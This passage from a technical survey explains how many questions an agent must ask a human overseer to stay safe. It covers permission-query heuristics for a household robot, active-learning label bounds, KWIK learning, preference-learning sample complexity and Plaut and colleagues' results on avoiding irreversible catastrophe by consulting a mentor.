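When a problem has this property, always asking the question with the largest expected gain is close to the best strategy. Golovin and Krause stated that this greedy strategy asks, on average, at most 1 + ln *Q* times as many questions as the best strategy, where *Q* is the number of sets to hit. Their proof contained an error, and *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) notes that the corrected proof gave only the square of that factor. According to *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024), the guarantee has since improved to 4(1 + ln *Q*) in general and to the original 1 + ln *Q* when the items are independent, as Zhang and colleagues assume permissions to be.

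But this guarantee covers a robot that knows which of its two lists it will be able to complete, and the robot learns that only when it has finished asking. Zhang and colleagues offer two heuristics that balance the lists. The simpler one, the set-cover heuristic, gives each feature a score:

score = *p* × (share of remaining blocking sets that contain it) + (1 − *p*) × (share of remaining routes that contain it),

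where *p* is the probability that the overseer will allow the feature.

Suppose one route needs permissions 1 and 2, and another needs permissions 1 and 3. The overseer grants permissions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The blocking sets are {1} and {2, 3}. Permission 1 scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and each of the others scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, so the robot asks for permission 1 first. Half the time the overseer refuses, and the robot stops after one question. Otherwise it asks for permission 2, and then for permission 3 only if the overseer refuses permission 2. The average is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions, which is the lowest possible.

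A robot that first checks the plan most likely to be allowed does worse, because it delays asking for permission 1, and a refusal there would rule out both routes. The routes are equally likely to be allowed, and the robot starts with the permission it is most likely to get, which is 2 or 3. Suppose it starts with 2. If it gets that permission, it still has to ask for permission 1. If it doesn't, it asks for permission 3 and, if it gets that (probability 0.6), for permission 1. It asks an average of 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.6) = 2.24 questions.

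The set-cover heuristic can go wrong too. If the probabilities are changed to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, permission 1 still has the highest score, at 0.55 against 0.5, but asking for it first takes 2.71 questions on average. A safe route exists with a probability of only 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.171, so the robot will probably have to prove that there isn't one. The quickest way to do that is to ask first for permissions 2 and 3, which the overseer will probably refuse. This order takes 2.09 questions on average.

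The second heuristic finds this order. It estimates how many questions remain by adding two terms:

- the probability that a safe plan exists, times the number of blocking sets left, divided by the most blocking sets that one question can be expected to hit
- the probability that no safe plan exists, times the number of routes left, divided by the most routes that one question can be expected to hit

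For each feature, the robot averages the estimates that would follow a yes and a no. It then asks about the feature with the lowest average. In this example, the estimate is about 1.2 further questions after asking for permission 2 and about 3.3 after asking for permission 1. Both figures are approximate, but they rank the two questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues left proving a limit on how far their heuristics can fall short to future work. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik, 2013) had already given a greedy rule with such a limit for a more general form of the problem. In the robot's terms, the rule pairs every route with every blocking set. A yes eliminates all pairs whose blocking set contains the feature, and a no eliminates all pairs whose route contains it. The robot asks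 the question that eliminates the most pairs on average, and when no pairs remain, it has ruled out either every route or every blocking set. With *R* routes and *B* blocking sets, it asks on average at most 1 + ln(*RB*) times as many questions as the best strategy. That factor is about 2.4 in the three-permission example, so the guarantee is weak for small problems. With the second set of probabilities, this rule also starts with permission 1 and averages 2.71 questions.

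### Tests with 14 and 40 carpets

Zhang and colleagues compared the heuristics on six-by-six grids with five walls and between 10 and 14 carpets, running 200 trials for each setting. Each carpet had its own random probability of being free. Both heuristics asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. The second came slightly closer but took a little more computing time. With 14 carpets, the best strategy took 41 seconds on average to compute each question.

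Simpler rules did well only in some conditions. Looking only for permissions worked well when the overseer allowed most carpets, and looking only for refusals worked well when the overseer refused most of them. Another rule was to ask about the feature whose answer would do most to make one outcome or the other likely. It nearly matched the set-cover heuristic when the probabilities could be anything from 0 to 1, but was much worse for some narrower ranges.

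The larger test used a ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls. Computing every route and blocking set would have taken too long, so the robot listed as many as it could in five seconds and chose its question from those. It then used the linear program to check whether it could stop. The average number of questions stayed below ten, and the second heuristic again did best.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't compute the best strategy on these larger grids, so they compared the heuristics with an oracle that knows all the answers in advance and asks only the questions needed to prove the outcome. That comparison can make a good strategy look poor. Deshpande and colleagues describe a problem in which the average number of questions an oracle needs stays constant as the number of features grows, while the number the best real strategy needs grows logarithmically. A heuristic may therefore ask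 more questions than the oracle because it doesn't know the answers in advance, a disadvantage every real strategy shares.

### How the number of questions grows

The simplest case to analyse is a single route that needs *m* independent permissions, each of which the overseer grants with probability *p*. One refusal closes the route, so the robot stops at the first no. It always asks the first question. It asks the second only if the first answer was yes, which has probability *p*, and the third only if the first two were, which has probability *p*². The average number of questions is therefore

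1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^(*m*−1) = (1 − *p*^*m*)/(1 − *p*).

For *m* = 20 and *p* = 0.9, this is (1 − 0.122)/0.1, or about 8.8.

| Permissions needed (*m*) | Chance of each (*p*) | Average queries | Chance that the whole route is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 59% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 8.8 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.003% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 18.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 63.4 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 100.0 | 0.004% |

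As *m* grows, the average number of questions never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 for *p* = 0.9. The average levels off because the robot almost always fails on a long route, usually early. Whenever the overseer does allow the whole route, the robot has asked all *m* questions. A long route is worth asking about only if it has a reasonable chance of being allowed. If *p* rises with *m* to keep that chance at one half, the average is 0.5/(1 − *p*), or roughly 0.72*m*, so it grows in proportion to the route's length.

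When the permissions have different probabilities, the robot should first ask for the one that the overseer is most likely to refuse. If the chances of approval are 0.5 and 0.9, that order takes 1.5 questions on average and the reverse takes 1.9. The rule is an old result about testing a system that works only if every part works. When the tests have unequal costs, the rule is to divide each test's cost by its chance of failure and start with the lowest ratio (Ünlüyurt, 2025, *Sequential testing problem*). If the overseer finds some questions harder than others, the robot could use the same ratio with effort in place of cost.

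The opposite case is a choice of *m* routes that need one permission each. The robot stops at the first yes, so it should begin with the permission most likely to be granted. With twenty routes and *p* = 0.9 for each, it asks 1.1 questions on average instead of 8.8, with the same number of relevant features. The number of questions depends on the layout of the routes as well as on how many features are relevant. Most buildings, including the one with the switch, combine the two cases.

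In the worst case, the robot asks about every relevant feature once. No strategy can do better in every layout, because a layout whose only route needs *m* permissions takes *m* questions if the overseer says yes to all of them.

Choosing the questions can take the computer far more work than answering them takes the overseer. Imagine ten rooms in a row, each with two exits that the robot isn't sure it may use. There are only 20 relevant features, so the overseer never has to answer more than 20 questions. But there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes, and DomPolicies might have to plan for up to 2²⁰ subsets, which is more than a million. If the robot runs out of time, it can ask about relevant features in any order and still ask at most 20 questions. If it can't work out which features are relevant, it can ask about all the unknown ones.

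### What the methods take for granted

Both papers assume that the robot has an accurate model of what its actions do. If the robot wrongly believes that a cart will fit through a gap without touching the wall, it will neither ask about the wall nor avoid it. Even with an accurate model, the linear program rules out any plan that has any chance of changing a locked feature, which in an unpredictable house could rule out every useful plan. Zhang and colleagues mention that a designer could instead limit how often the robot is expected to enter unsafe states, which gives up the strict guarantee. They also assume that nothing changes unless the robot changes it, so their model doesn't cover a cat that wanders about on its own.

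The list of features is a more serious weakness. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone gives the robot this list and that the overseer understands it. The rule that everything unknown counts as locked protects only what is on the list. If no feature records the cat's location, the robot can let it out while obeying every constraint and asking every relevant question. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) similarly criticizes several approaches to side effects, including constrained optimization, for relying heavily on how faithfully the agent represents its surroundings. Adding more features helps, and irrelevant ones add no work for the overseer, but a designer can't add a feature nobody has thought of.

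Some later work does not use a list of permissions. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the agent's reward function leaves out some undesirable effects, and the agent learns a penalty for them from human feedback. It chooses its requests partly by how much information it expects them to provide. A learned penalty can apply to situations that nobody asked about, but the robot no longer needs explicit permission before it changes something. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) says it is unclear how well an agent can learn from human oversight to avoid side effects.

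The limit of one question per feature also holds only if permission to change one feature doesn't depend on the others. An overseer might not mind either of two doors being open, but object to both at once because the cat could then get outside. Ten doors have 45 pairs, and more than a thousand combinations if groups of any size might matter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case, such conditions could force DomPolicies to consider as many combinations as there are states. The robot can avoid this by treating any feature with conditions attached as locked or as something it must put back, which is safe but may rule out a route the overseer would have allowed.

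Whether the answers are independent matters most for the averages. An overseer who refuses to let the robot move one box because it holds glasses is likely to refuse the next box as well. Suppose that the answers for the route with 20 permissions always agree, with a 90% chance that they are all yes. A robot that asks for every permission separately now needs 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.1 questions on average, about twice the 8.8 for independent answers, because it meets an early refusal less often. If it knows that the answers agree, one question is enough. Connections between answers can therefore greatly reduce the number of questions, but only if the robot knows about them. Grouping permissions is based on this idea.

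Correlations between answers also make good questions much harder to choose. Ünlüyurt's review reports that finding the best order is NP-complete even for a single route if the answers can depend on each other in any way, though a known method stays within four times the best average. Problems with more structure are harder still. Ghuge, Moondra and Singh (2026), in *Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations*, discuss finding any *k* working items among *n*, as when a robot needs any *k* of *n* permissions. When the answers are independent, a fixed list of questions takes at most a constant factor more than the best strategy that adapts to each answer. When they aren't, that factor can grow as a power of *n*, and no efficient adaptive method can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than *n*^0.16. Ghuge and colleagues get a much better guarantee, a factor proportional to log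 *k*, when each answer depends on two hidden causes and is yes if either is present. A robot might be in that position if it knew why the overseer objects to things, and not just how often.

Wrong probabilities are less dangerous than a wrong model. They lead the robot to ask its questions in a poor order, but they don't change what it may do or raise the maximum of one question per relevant feature. Wrong answers do change what it may do. If the overseer mistakenly forbids a side effect, the robot can end up taking a longer route or reporting that no safe plan exists. Mistakenly allowing one permits what the questions were meant to prevent, and neither method would reveal the error, since the robot asks about each feature only once.

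## What active-learning theory says about the number of questions

Zhang and colleagues' robot skips most questions because the answers wouldn't change its plan. An agent that must learn a general rule, such as which boxes the overseer would lift, needs other ways to ask fewer questions.

However an agent chooses its yes/no questions, it needs at least log₂ *N* of them in the worst case to tell *N* rules apart, because *k* questions have only 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. If all the rules are equally likely, the average number of questions is also at least log₂ *N*.

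With 1,024 rules, the agent needs at least 10 questions, and 10 are enough if each one halves the set. If each answer eliminates only one rule, it may need 1,023. For example, suppose exactly one of 1,024 boxes in a row is fragile. If the overseer knows which one, the agent can find it in 10 questions by asking "Is it to the left of this box?" If the agent can only ask "Is this box fragile?", it may hear "no" 1,023 times.

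When an agent must learn *m* independent permissions, choosing its questions cleverly doesn't reduce the number it needs. There are 2ᵐ possible combinations, so learning all the permissions takes *m* yes-or-no questions, the same as asking for each in turn. The agent can ask fewer questions only when it doesn't need to know every permission, as with the robot that stopped once it knew whether a safe route existed.

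### When choosing the cases helps

In active learning, a learner chooses which of many unlabelled cases a person should label. A passive learner gets labels for cases drawn at random. A learner's label complexity is the number of labels it needs, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses this as the main measure of an active learner's performance.

In the box example, the mentor lifts a box only if it weighs less than some limit. The agent must predict the mentor's choices and be wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of the boxes it meets. A passive learner needs on the order of 1/*ε* labelled boxes. An active learner can weigh that many boxes itself, line them up by weight and ask the mentor about the middle one. The answer also reveals the mentor's choice for every box on one side, so the learner repeats the process on the other side and finishes after about log₂(1/*ε*) questions. For *ε*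 = 0.1%, that is about 10 labels instead of 1,000. This rule was unlearnable when an opponent chose the boxes, but here the boxes come from a fixed source and the agent chooses which to ask about.

Dasgupta showed in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that a slightly richer rule can remove the whole advantage. Suppose the mentor lifts only boxes between two weights. If a fifth of all boxes fall in that range, the agent finds one after about five random questions, and two binary searches then locate the ends of the range. But if only one box in a thousand falls in the range, finding the first one takes about a thousand questions, because each "no" rules out only the narrow ranges that contain the box asked about. Dasgupta proved that any way of choosing the questions needs on the order of 1/*ε* of them, as in passive learning.

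The same is true if the mentor lifts everything except boxes in one narrow range. This case is closer to that of an agent trying to avoid harm, since nearly all of what the agent does is harmless.

Sometimes the agent can replace human answers with more exploration. In another of Dasgupta's examples, most cases are points on a circle, and the rule assigns "no" only to a small arc that could be anywhere. The rest are rare points on a second circle, which every possible rule divides in half. A binary search on the second circle shows where to look on the first, so the number of labels falls back to the order of log(1/*ε*). But if the rare points make up a share *τ* of all cases, the agent has to look through about 1/*τ* unlabelled cases to find them.

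Dasgupta measures the difficulty of a problem by its splitting index, *ρ*. The agent must eliminate at least one rule from every pair of rules that differ too much, and *ρ* is the share of those pairs for which a good question does this whatever the answer. The agent needs at least 1/*ρ* labels and at most about *d*/*ρ* (ignoring logarithmic factors), where *d* is the VC dimension. The splitting index is one half for the single weight limit but can be as low as *ε* for a very narrow range.

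In 2008, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman argued that such results look worse than they are, because in the limit active learning still needs fewer questions than passive learning, often exponentially fewer. For the boxes, the long search for a narrow range happens only once, and after that each gain in accuracy takes few questions. If there is no such range, an agent that assumes so is right from the start. But an agent that asks in order to avoid harm needs to know that it is right, and it can't know this without checking about 1/*ε* cases.

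### The disagreement coefficient

Most later work uses a different measure, which *Activized Learning* (2011) traces to a 2007 paper by Hanneke. It is easier to calculate than the splitting index and works even when some answers are wrong, but its bounds are sometimes looser. Under this measure, as *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015) explains, a problem is easy if good rules disagree on only a small fraction of cases, because the agent can then concentrate on those.

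Let the distance between two rules be the probability that they give different answers on a random case. Take every rule within distance *r* of the best rule, *h*\*, and let DIS(*h*\*, *r*) be the set of cases on which those rules don't all agree. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) defines the disagreement coefficient as

*θ* = the largest value, over all *r* > 0, of Pr(a random case is in DIS(*h*\*, *r*)) / *r*.

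For the weight limit, nearby rules set the limit slightly higher or lower. They disagree on a share *r* of the boxes on each side, so *θ* is 2. Suppose instead that the mentor lifts only boxes in some weight range, and the range turns out to be empty. Every range that contains a share *r* of the boxes is within distance *r* of the truth, and together those ranges cover all the boxes. The ratio is therefore 1/*r*, which grows without limit as *r* shrinks.

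When every answer fits some rule in the class, the agent can look at cases one by one and ask only when the surviving rules disagree. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) gives the number of labels as roughly *θ* × *d* × log(1/*ε*), leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. If all surviving rules are within *r* of the truth, they disagree on at most a share *θr* of cases.
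2. After about *θd* answers on such cases, every surviving rule is wrong on less than 1/(2*θ*) of them.
3. The survivors' overall error is then below *θr* × 1/(2*θ*) = *r*/2.

Each batch of *θd* answers therefore halves the remaining error, and reaching *ε* takes about log₂(1/*ε*) batches.

Noise can make the number of questions grow faster as the agent aims for greater accuracy. Let *ν* be the share of answers that even the best rule in the class gets wrong, because the overseer makes mistakes or because no rule in the class exactly matches what the overseer wants. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* notes that, in the worst case, the number of questions must include a term proportional to *ν* times the number of cases the agent examines. Getting within *ε* of the best rule's error rate takes on the order of *dν*/*ε*² cases, so this term is of order *dν*²/*ε*². If *ν* is 5%, reducing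 *ε* from 1% to 0.1% raises *ν*²/*ε*² from 25 to 2,500, while log₂(1/*ε*) rises only from 6.6 to 10.

Binary search is therefore a poor guide to how many questions an agent needs for high accuracy when answers are inconsistent. Active learning can still help. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) describes a method that never needs more labels than ordinary supervised learning and needs exponentially fewer for some problems.

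Savings in practice have often been small. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) found that with few labels, active learning improved results by only 1–4% over random sampling, while making altered copies of labelled examples and learning from unlabelled ones improved them by up to 60%. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a person corrected a detector's errors in 15 categories of images. Choosing which cases to review made no significant difference to final accuracy in any category, though for metal nuts it cut the number of rounds needed to reach the best result from 9 to 4. The person had time to review all the errors in either order, so the test could show faster improvement but could hardly show higher final accuracy.

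Active learning can greatly reduce the data needed in problems with the right structure. In *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026), a learner has to find the best action in each of many situations, and rewards depend on *d* features. On one hard family of problems, letting the learner choose the situations shrinks the quantity that determines its data requirement to at most 8/*d* of the original, which is at most a tenth with 80 features.

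### Agents that must never guess wrong

Even a low error rate allows some errors. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a stricter kind of learning. At each step, the agent receives a case, which an opponent may have chosen, and either answers or says "I don't know". When it says "I don't know", it sees the correct answer. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the agent must keep the probability of failure below a set level. Its performance is measured by how many times it says "I don't know", which is the number of queries for an agent that asks before acting.

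Let *H* be a finite set of rules that contains the right one, and suppose the overseers' answers contain no noise. The agent keeps every rule that fits the answers so far. If the remaining rules all agree on the current case, it answers; otherwise it asks the overseers. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so the agent asks at most |*H*| − 1 questions.

An agent that is allowed to guess can follow the majority of the surviving rules instead. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so the agent makes at most log₂ |*H*| mistakes. With 1,024 rules, an agent that never guesses asks at most 1,023 questions, while one that guesses makes at most 10 mistakes.

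In the fragile-box example, an agent that has to classify the boxes one at a time without ever being wrong may have to ask about 1,023 of them. An agent that assumes every box is sturdy asks no questions and makes only one mistake, but that mistake breaks the fragile one.

Allowing a single mistake considerably reduces the number of questions. Suppose the agent follows the majority of the surviving rules when at most 32 disagree, and asks otherwise. Each question then eliminates at least 33 rules, so it asks at most 30 times. If it guesses wrong, at most 32 rules remain, and it can find the correct one with at most 31 more questions. The total is at most about 60 for any set of 1,024 rules, provided someone tells the agent when it has guessed wrong.

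For some rules, the difference is exponential. Suppose the overseer allows an action only if it meets every condition on some list, which could include any of *n* yes/no conditions. Li and colleagues state that a guessing agent learns such a rule with at most *n* + 1 mistakes, while one that never guesses may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) questions. For *n* = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with about a million questions. A "no" gives the cautious agent little information, because it shows that at least one unmet condition is on the list but not which one.

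The guessing agent in this example refuses whenever it is in doubt, so it never does anything forbidden, and its only mistakes are refusals of actions the overseer would have allowed. Someone still has to tell the agent which refusals were mistakes. If the overseer reviews every refusal to find out, each review takes as much attention as answering one of the million questions that guessing seemed to avoid.

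An agent can ask far fewer questions if it knows the form of the rule. Li and colleagues describe a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and an agent that learned about each group separately might have to ask about all of them. But there are only 90 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker, so an agent that knows the rule has this form needs at most 89 questions. It actually needs fewer, because the first answer rules out at least nine pairs.

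Numerical answers can help even more. If each route's total cost is a weighted sum of *d* features, an agent that sees exact costs needs at most *d* answers. For example, if a route with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1, then one with (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, so the agent doesn't have to ask about it. With noisy answers, the bound Li and colleagues report rises from *d* to the order of *d*³/*ε*⁴, where *ε* is the accuracy, leaving out logarithmic factors. For ten features and *ε* = 0.1, it rises from 10 to the order of ten million. This is an upper limit for one method, so the true requirement may be lower.

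### Learning what the overseer values

Structure also helps when an agent learns preferences. Sorting *n* items by comparing pairs normally takes about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons, or nearly 10,000 for 1,000 items. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) assumes that each item is a point in a *d*-dimensional space and that people prefer items closer to some ideal point. The number of possible rankings then grows only like *n*^(2*d*), so the counting bound grows like *d* log *n*. The paper's method chooses which pairs to compare and needs slightly more than *d* log *n* comparisons on average. With randomly chosen pairs, it would need almost all of the 499,500 possible comparisons for 1,000 items.

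Agents can also learn what people value from demonstrations. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a person has the same background values, such as courtesy to other drivers, in every task, and each task adds its own known reward, such as one for parking the car. If the agent can design the tasks, on the order of log(1/*ε*) demonstrations are enough for it to learn the background reward of every state to within *ε*, however many states there are.

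To do this, the agent gives the person two options in each state: stay there, or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. It also adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. The person's choice shows whether the state's background reward and the added amount sum to more than zero. By changing the added amounts from task to task, the agent runs a binary search in every state at once. With 100 unknown rewards between −1 and 1, the agent needs seven demonstrations to learn them all to within 0.01. But each demonstration contains 100 choices, so the person makes 700 choices, and the counting bound still holds.

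If the agent can't choose the tasks, it proposes a plan for each one, and the person demonstrates a better plan whenever the proposal falls short by more than *ε*. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in *d* dimensions, that contains all the rewards still possible, and plans for the reward at its centre. Each such mistake lets the agent cut the ellipsoid through the centre and discard one side. Amin and colleagues prove that the agent makes at most 2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d*/*ε*) mistakes, which is about 1,570 for *d* = 10 and *ε* = 0.01. They also prove that some sequences of tasks force any agent to make on the order of *d* log(1/*ε*) mistakes.

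This limit covers the demonstrations but not the reviews. The person has to judge every proposal, including the good ones, and the agent generally can't tell when it has learned enough for the reviews to stop. If each review counts as a query, the number of queries grows with the number of tasks.

The number of questions also depends on how close the choices are. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that faces *T* situations in turn and can ask an overseer to compare two actions. The agent keeps every account of the overseer's preferences that fits the answers well enough, and works out which action is best under each. If the same action is best under all of them, the agent takes it without asking; otherwise it asks for a comparison.

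Ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of actions, the number of questions is at most on the order of *D*²/Δ², and it never exceeds *T*. Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other. *D* is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest series of cases in which earlier answers never determine the next one. If preferences are a weighted sum of *d* features, *D* is about *d*. With *D* = 10, the formula gives 400 for a margin of 0.5 and 40,000 for a margin of 0.05. For tasks with *H* steps, the agent runs a separate copy of the method for each step, which multiplies the bound by *H*.

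When two options are almost equally good, an agent needs many questions to learn which is better, but choosing the wrong one does little damage. It can therefore save questions by leaving such choices unsettled. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, calculate the savings for an agent that carries out two policies in each of *T* episodes and asks for a comparison only if it is uncertain enough about the answer. For any *β* up to one half, the agent can limit its regret, compared with the best policy, to the order of *T*^(1−*β*) by asking on the order of *T*^(2*β*) questions. No method can improve on this dependence on *T* for every problem.

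For a million episodes, ignoring constants, the trade-off looks like this:

| *β* | Questions | Regret compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Cutting the regret to a tenth takes a hundred times as many questions.

An agent can avoid asking about how its environment works if it explores first. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023), the agent collects varied courses of action without any feedback, then asks a person for all the comparisons in one batch. The number of comparisons is on the order of *κ*²*d*²/*ε*², where *d* is the number of reward features and *ε* is how far the final policy may fall short of the best. This formula leaves out the length of an episode. An earlier method needed additional answers, whose number grew with the number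 of actions and the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 features, those additional answers alone come to 100,000,000/*ε*².

The factor *κ* can be very large. Zhan and colleagues assume that people nearly always choose correctly when one option is much better, and choose almost at random when the two are close. An answer about two very different options therefore reveals little about the size of the difference. If the total rewards of two options can differ by up to *x*, *κ* is 2 + e^*x* + e^(−*x*), which is about 5 for *x* = 1 and 22,000 for *x* = 10. Since the bound contains *κ*², raising *x* from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound by nearly 19 million. The differences are usually much smaller when people compare single actions instead of whole courses of action, which makes the bound much smaller too.

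Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, remove the dependence on accuracy by asking only whether an action in a given state is good or bad. The reward can only be 1 or 0, so rounding a close enough estimate makes it exactly right. Their agent needs on the order of *H* × *D*² answers, where *H* is the number of steps in an episode and *D* here measures the complexity of the person's pattern of answers. The answers may be noisy, but each must be right with probability clearly above one half. The number of questions rises steeply if the person is close to guessing.

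### What happens to mistakes during learning

These bounds treat the agent's mistakes very differently, so a lower number doesn't always mean that the agent needs less help to stay safe.

| Result | Questions grow with | Mistakes while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to the number of possible rules | Not allowed |
| Jamieson and Nowak | *d* log *n* | None, since the agent only asks |
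| Amin and colleagues, agent designs the tasks | log(1/*ε*) demonstrations | None, since the agent only watches |
| Amin and colleagues, tasks arrive from outside | *d*² log(*d*/*ε*) demonstrations, plus a review of every task | Allowed up to the same number |
| Sekhari and colleagues | *D*²/Δ², up to *T* | Added to regret |
| Wu and Sun | *T*^(2*β*) | Added to regret |
| Zhan and colleagues | *κ*²*d*²/*ε*² | Ignored during exploration |
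| Kong and Yang | *H* × *D*² | Ignored during exploration |

Exploring first keeps the number of questions low because the agent can try anything before it asks. A household robot exploring this way would dirty the carpet and let the cat out before asking its first question. Counting mistakes toward regret is less permissive, but it still assumes that each mistake does limited damage. In Wu and Sun's model, every episode begins from the same starting state, so a robot that falls down the stairs loses at most one episode's reward and starts the next episode intact.

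## Asking when a mistake cannot be undone

A robot that falls down the stairs in a real house will still be damaged when it starts its next task. When a mistake can end the job, the agent has to ask before it acts, and it has to recognize when to ask without having tried the dangerous action.

### The "Heaven or Hell" problem

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a very small MDP. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where every later step has a high reward (say 1), and the other leads to Hell, where every later step has a low one (say 0). The agent can find out which action is which only by choosing one, and it can't leave Heaven or Hell once it gets there. Swapping the two actions gives an equally possible world, so whatever rule the agent follows, it has at least a 50% chance of going to Hell in at least one of the two worlds. In that world,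 its expected regret over *T* steps compared with the best policy is at least about *T*/2, and more experience doesn't help because the agent can't choose again.

Most learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some methods reset the agent at regular intervals, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A third approach is to judge the agent only on the states it reached, so an agent stuck forever in a terrible state gets a perfect score. Other researchers give the agent enough knowledge in advance to avoid these mistakes, such as an exact list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe. Zhang and colleagues' robot also has prior knowledge, because it knows what each of its actions will change.

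Plaut and colleagues study an agent that cannot reset its environment and has no model of it. A mentor can show the agent how to reach Heaven without the agent having to visit Hell.

### Survival as a product

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues began with an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. At each step the agent sees a state and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of its payoffs.

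Small risks compound when they recur, because the chances of staying safe multiply across steps. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of getting through 100,000.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because people can see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of its own. The mentor may be imperfect, but must have some chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that perhaps nobody should build it if no such person exists.

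Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero as *T* grows. Ordinary online learning only requires regret to grow more slowly than *T*, and an agent could meet that standard and still be certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. The agent can't undo a risk it has already taken, so it must know how long the job will last and be more careful from the first step of a longer one. If it doesn't know, it can plan for a short job and start again with a longer plan whenever the job outlasts the current plan.

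### Why a small share of questions can fail

Suppose the number of questions is *o*(*T*), so that the agent asks ever more rarely as the job gets longer. Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof uses the following family of environments:

1. Each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions.
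2. The range is cut into *f* equal sections, with a coin toss for each section to decide which action is right there. The right action is perfectly safe.
3. The wrong action is safe at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability *L*/(2*f*). Its average risk across the section is *L*/(4*f*).

The number *L* limits how quickly the risk can change from one state to the next. Because the risk falls to zero at the edges of each section, the coin toss in one section has no effect on its neighbours. The agent therefore learns from one answer what to do throughout that section, but learns nothing about any other section.

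If the agent asks *q* questions and there are many more sections than that, it has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly (1 − *L*/(4*f*))^(*T*/2), which is close to e^(−*LT*/(8*f*)).

The result depends on how many sections there are. With few sections, the agent can ask about most of them. If there are as many sections as steps, a wrong guess does so little harm that the agent has an 88% chance of avoiding catastrophe for *L* = 1, however long the job. The proof uses a number in between, *f* = √(*qT*). The exponent is then −(*L*/8) × √(*T*/*q*), which goes to minus infinity as the job gets longer if *q* is *o*(*T*).

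For an agent that asks √*T* questions, with *L* = 1, the approximate figures are:

| Steps | Questions | Sections | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 2% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0004% |

At a million steps, the average wrong guess has only about an eight-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent makes around half a million wrong guesses. If it asked on a fixed 1% of steps instead, √(*T*/*q*) would stay at 10, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe in the same construction would be about 30% however long the job lasted.

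In both versions of the proof, the mentor always avoids catastrophe and the agent almost never does. The early version defined regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and this difference tends to 1, the worst possible value. The published version takes the logarithm of each chance before subtracting, so worst-case regret grows without limit.

The theorem covers the worst case over all mentors, including one whose behaviour amounts to thousands of unrelated coin tosses. An agent could learn such behaviour only by asking about it piece by piece. The class of possible mentors in the proof has VC dimension *f*, which grows with the length of the job. A mentor who follows a simple rule, such as lifting every box below some weight, is far easier to learn from.

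### What the agent needs to assume

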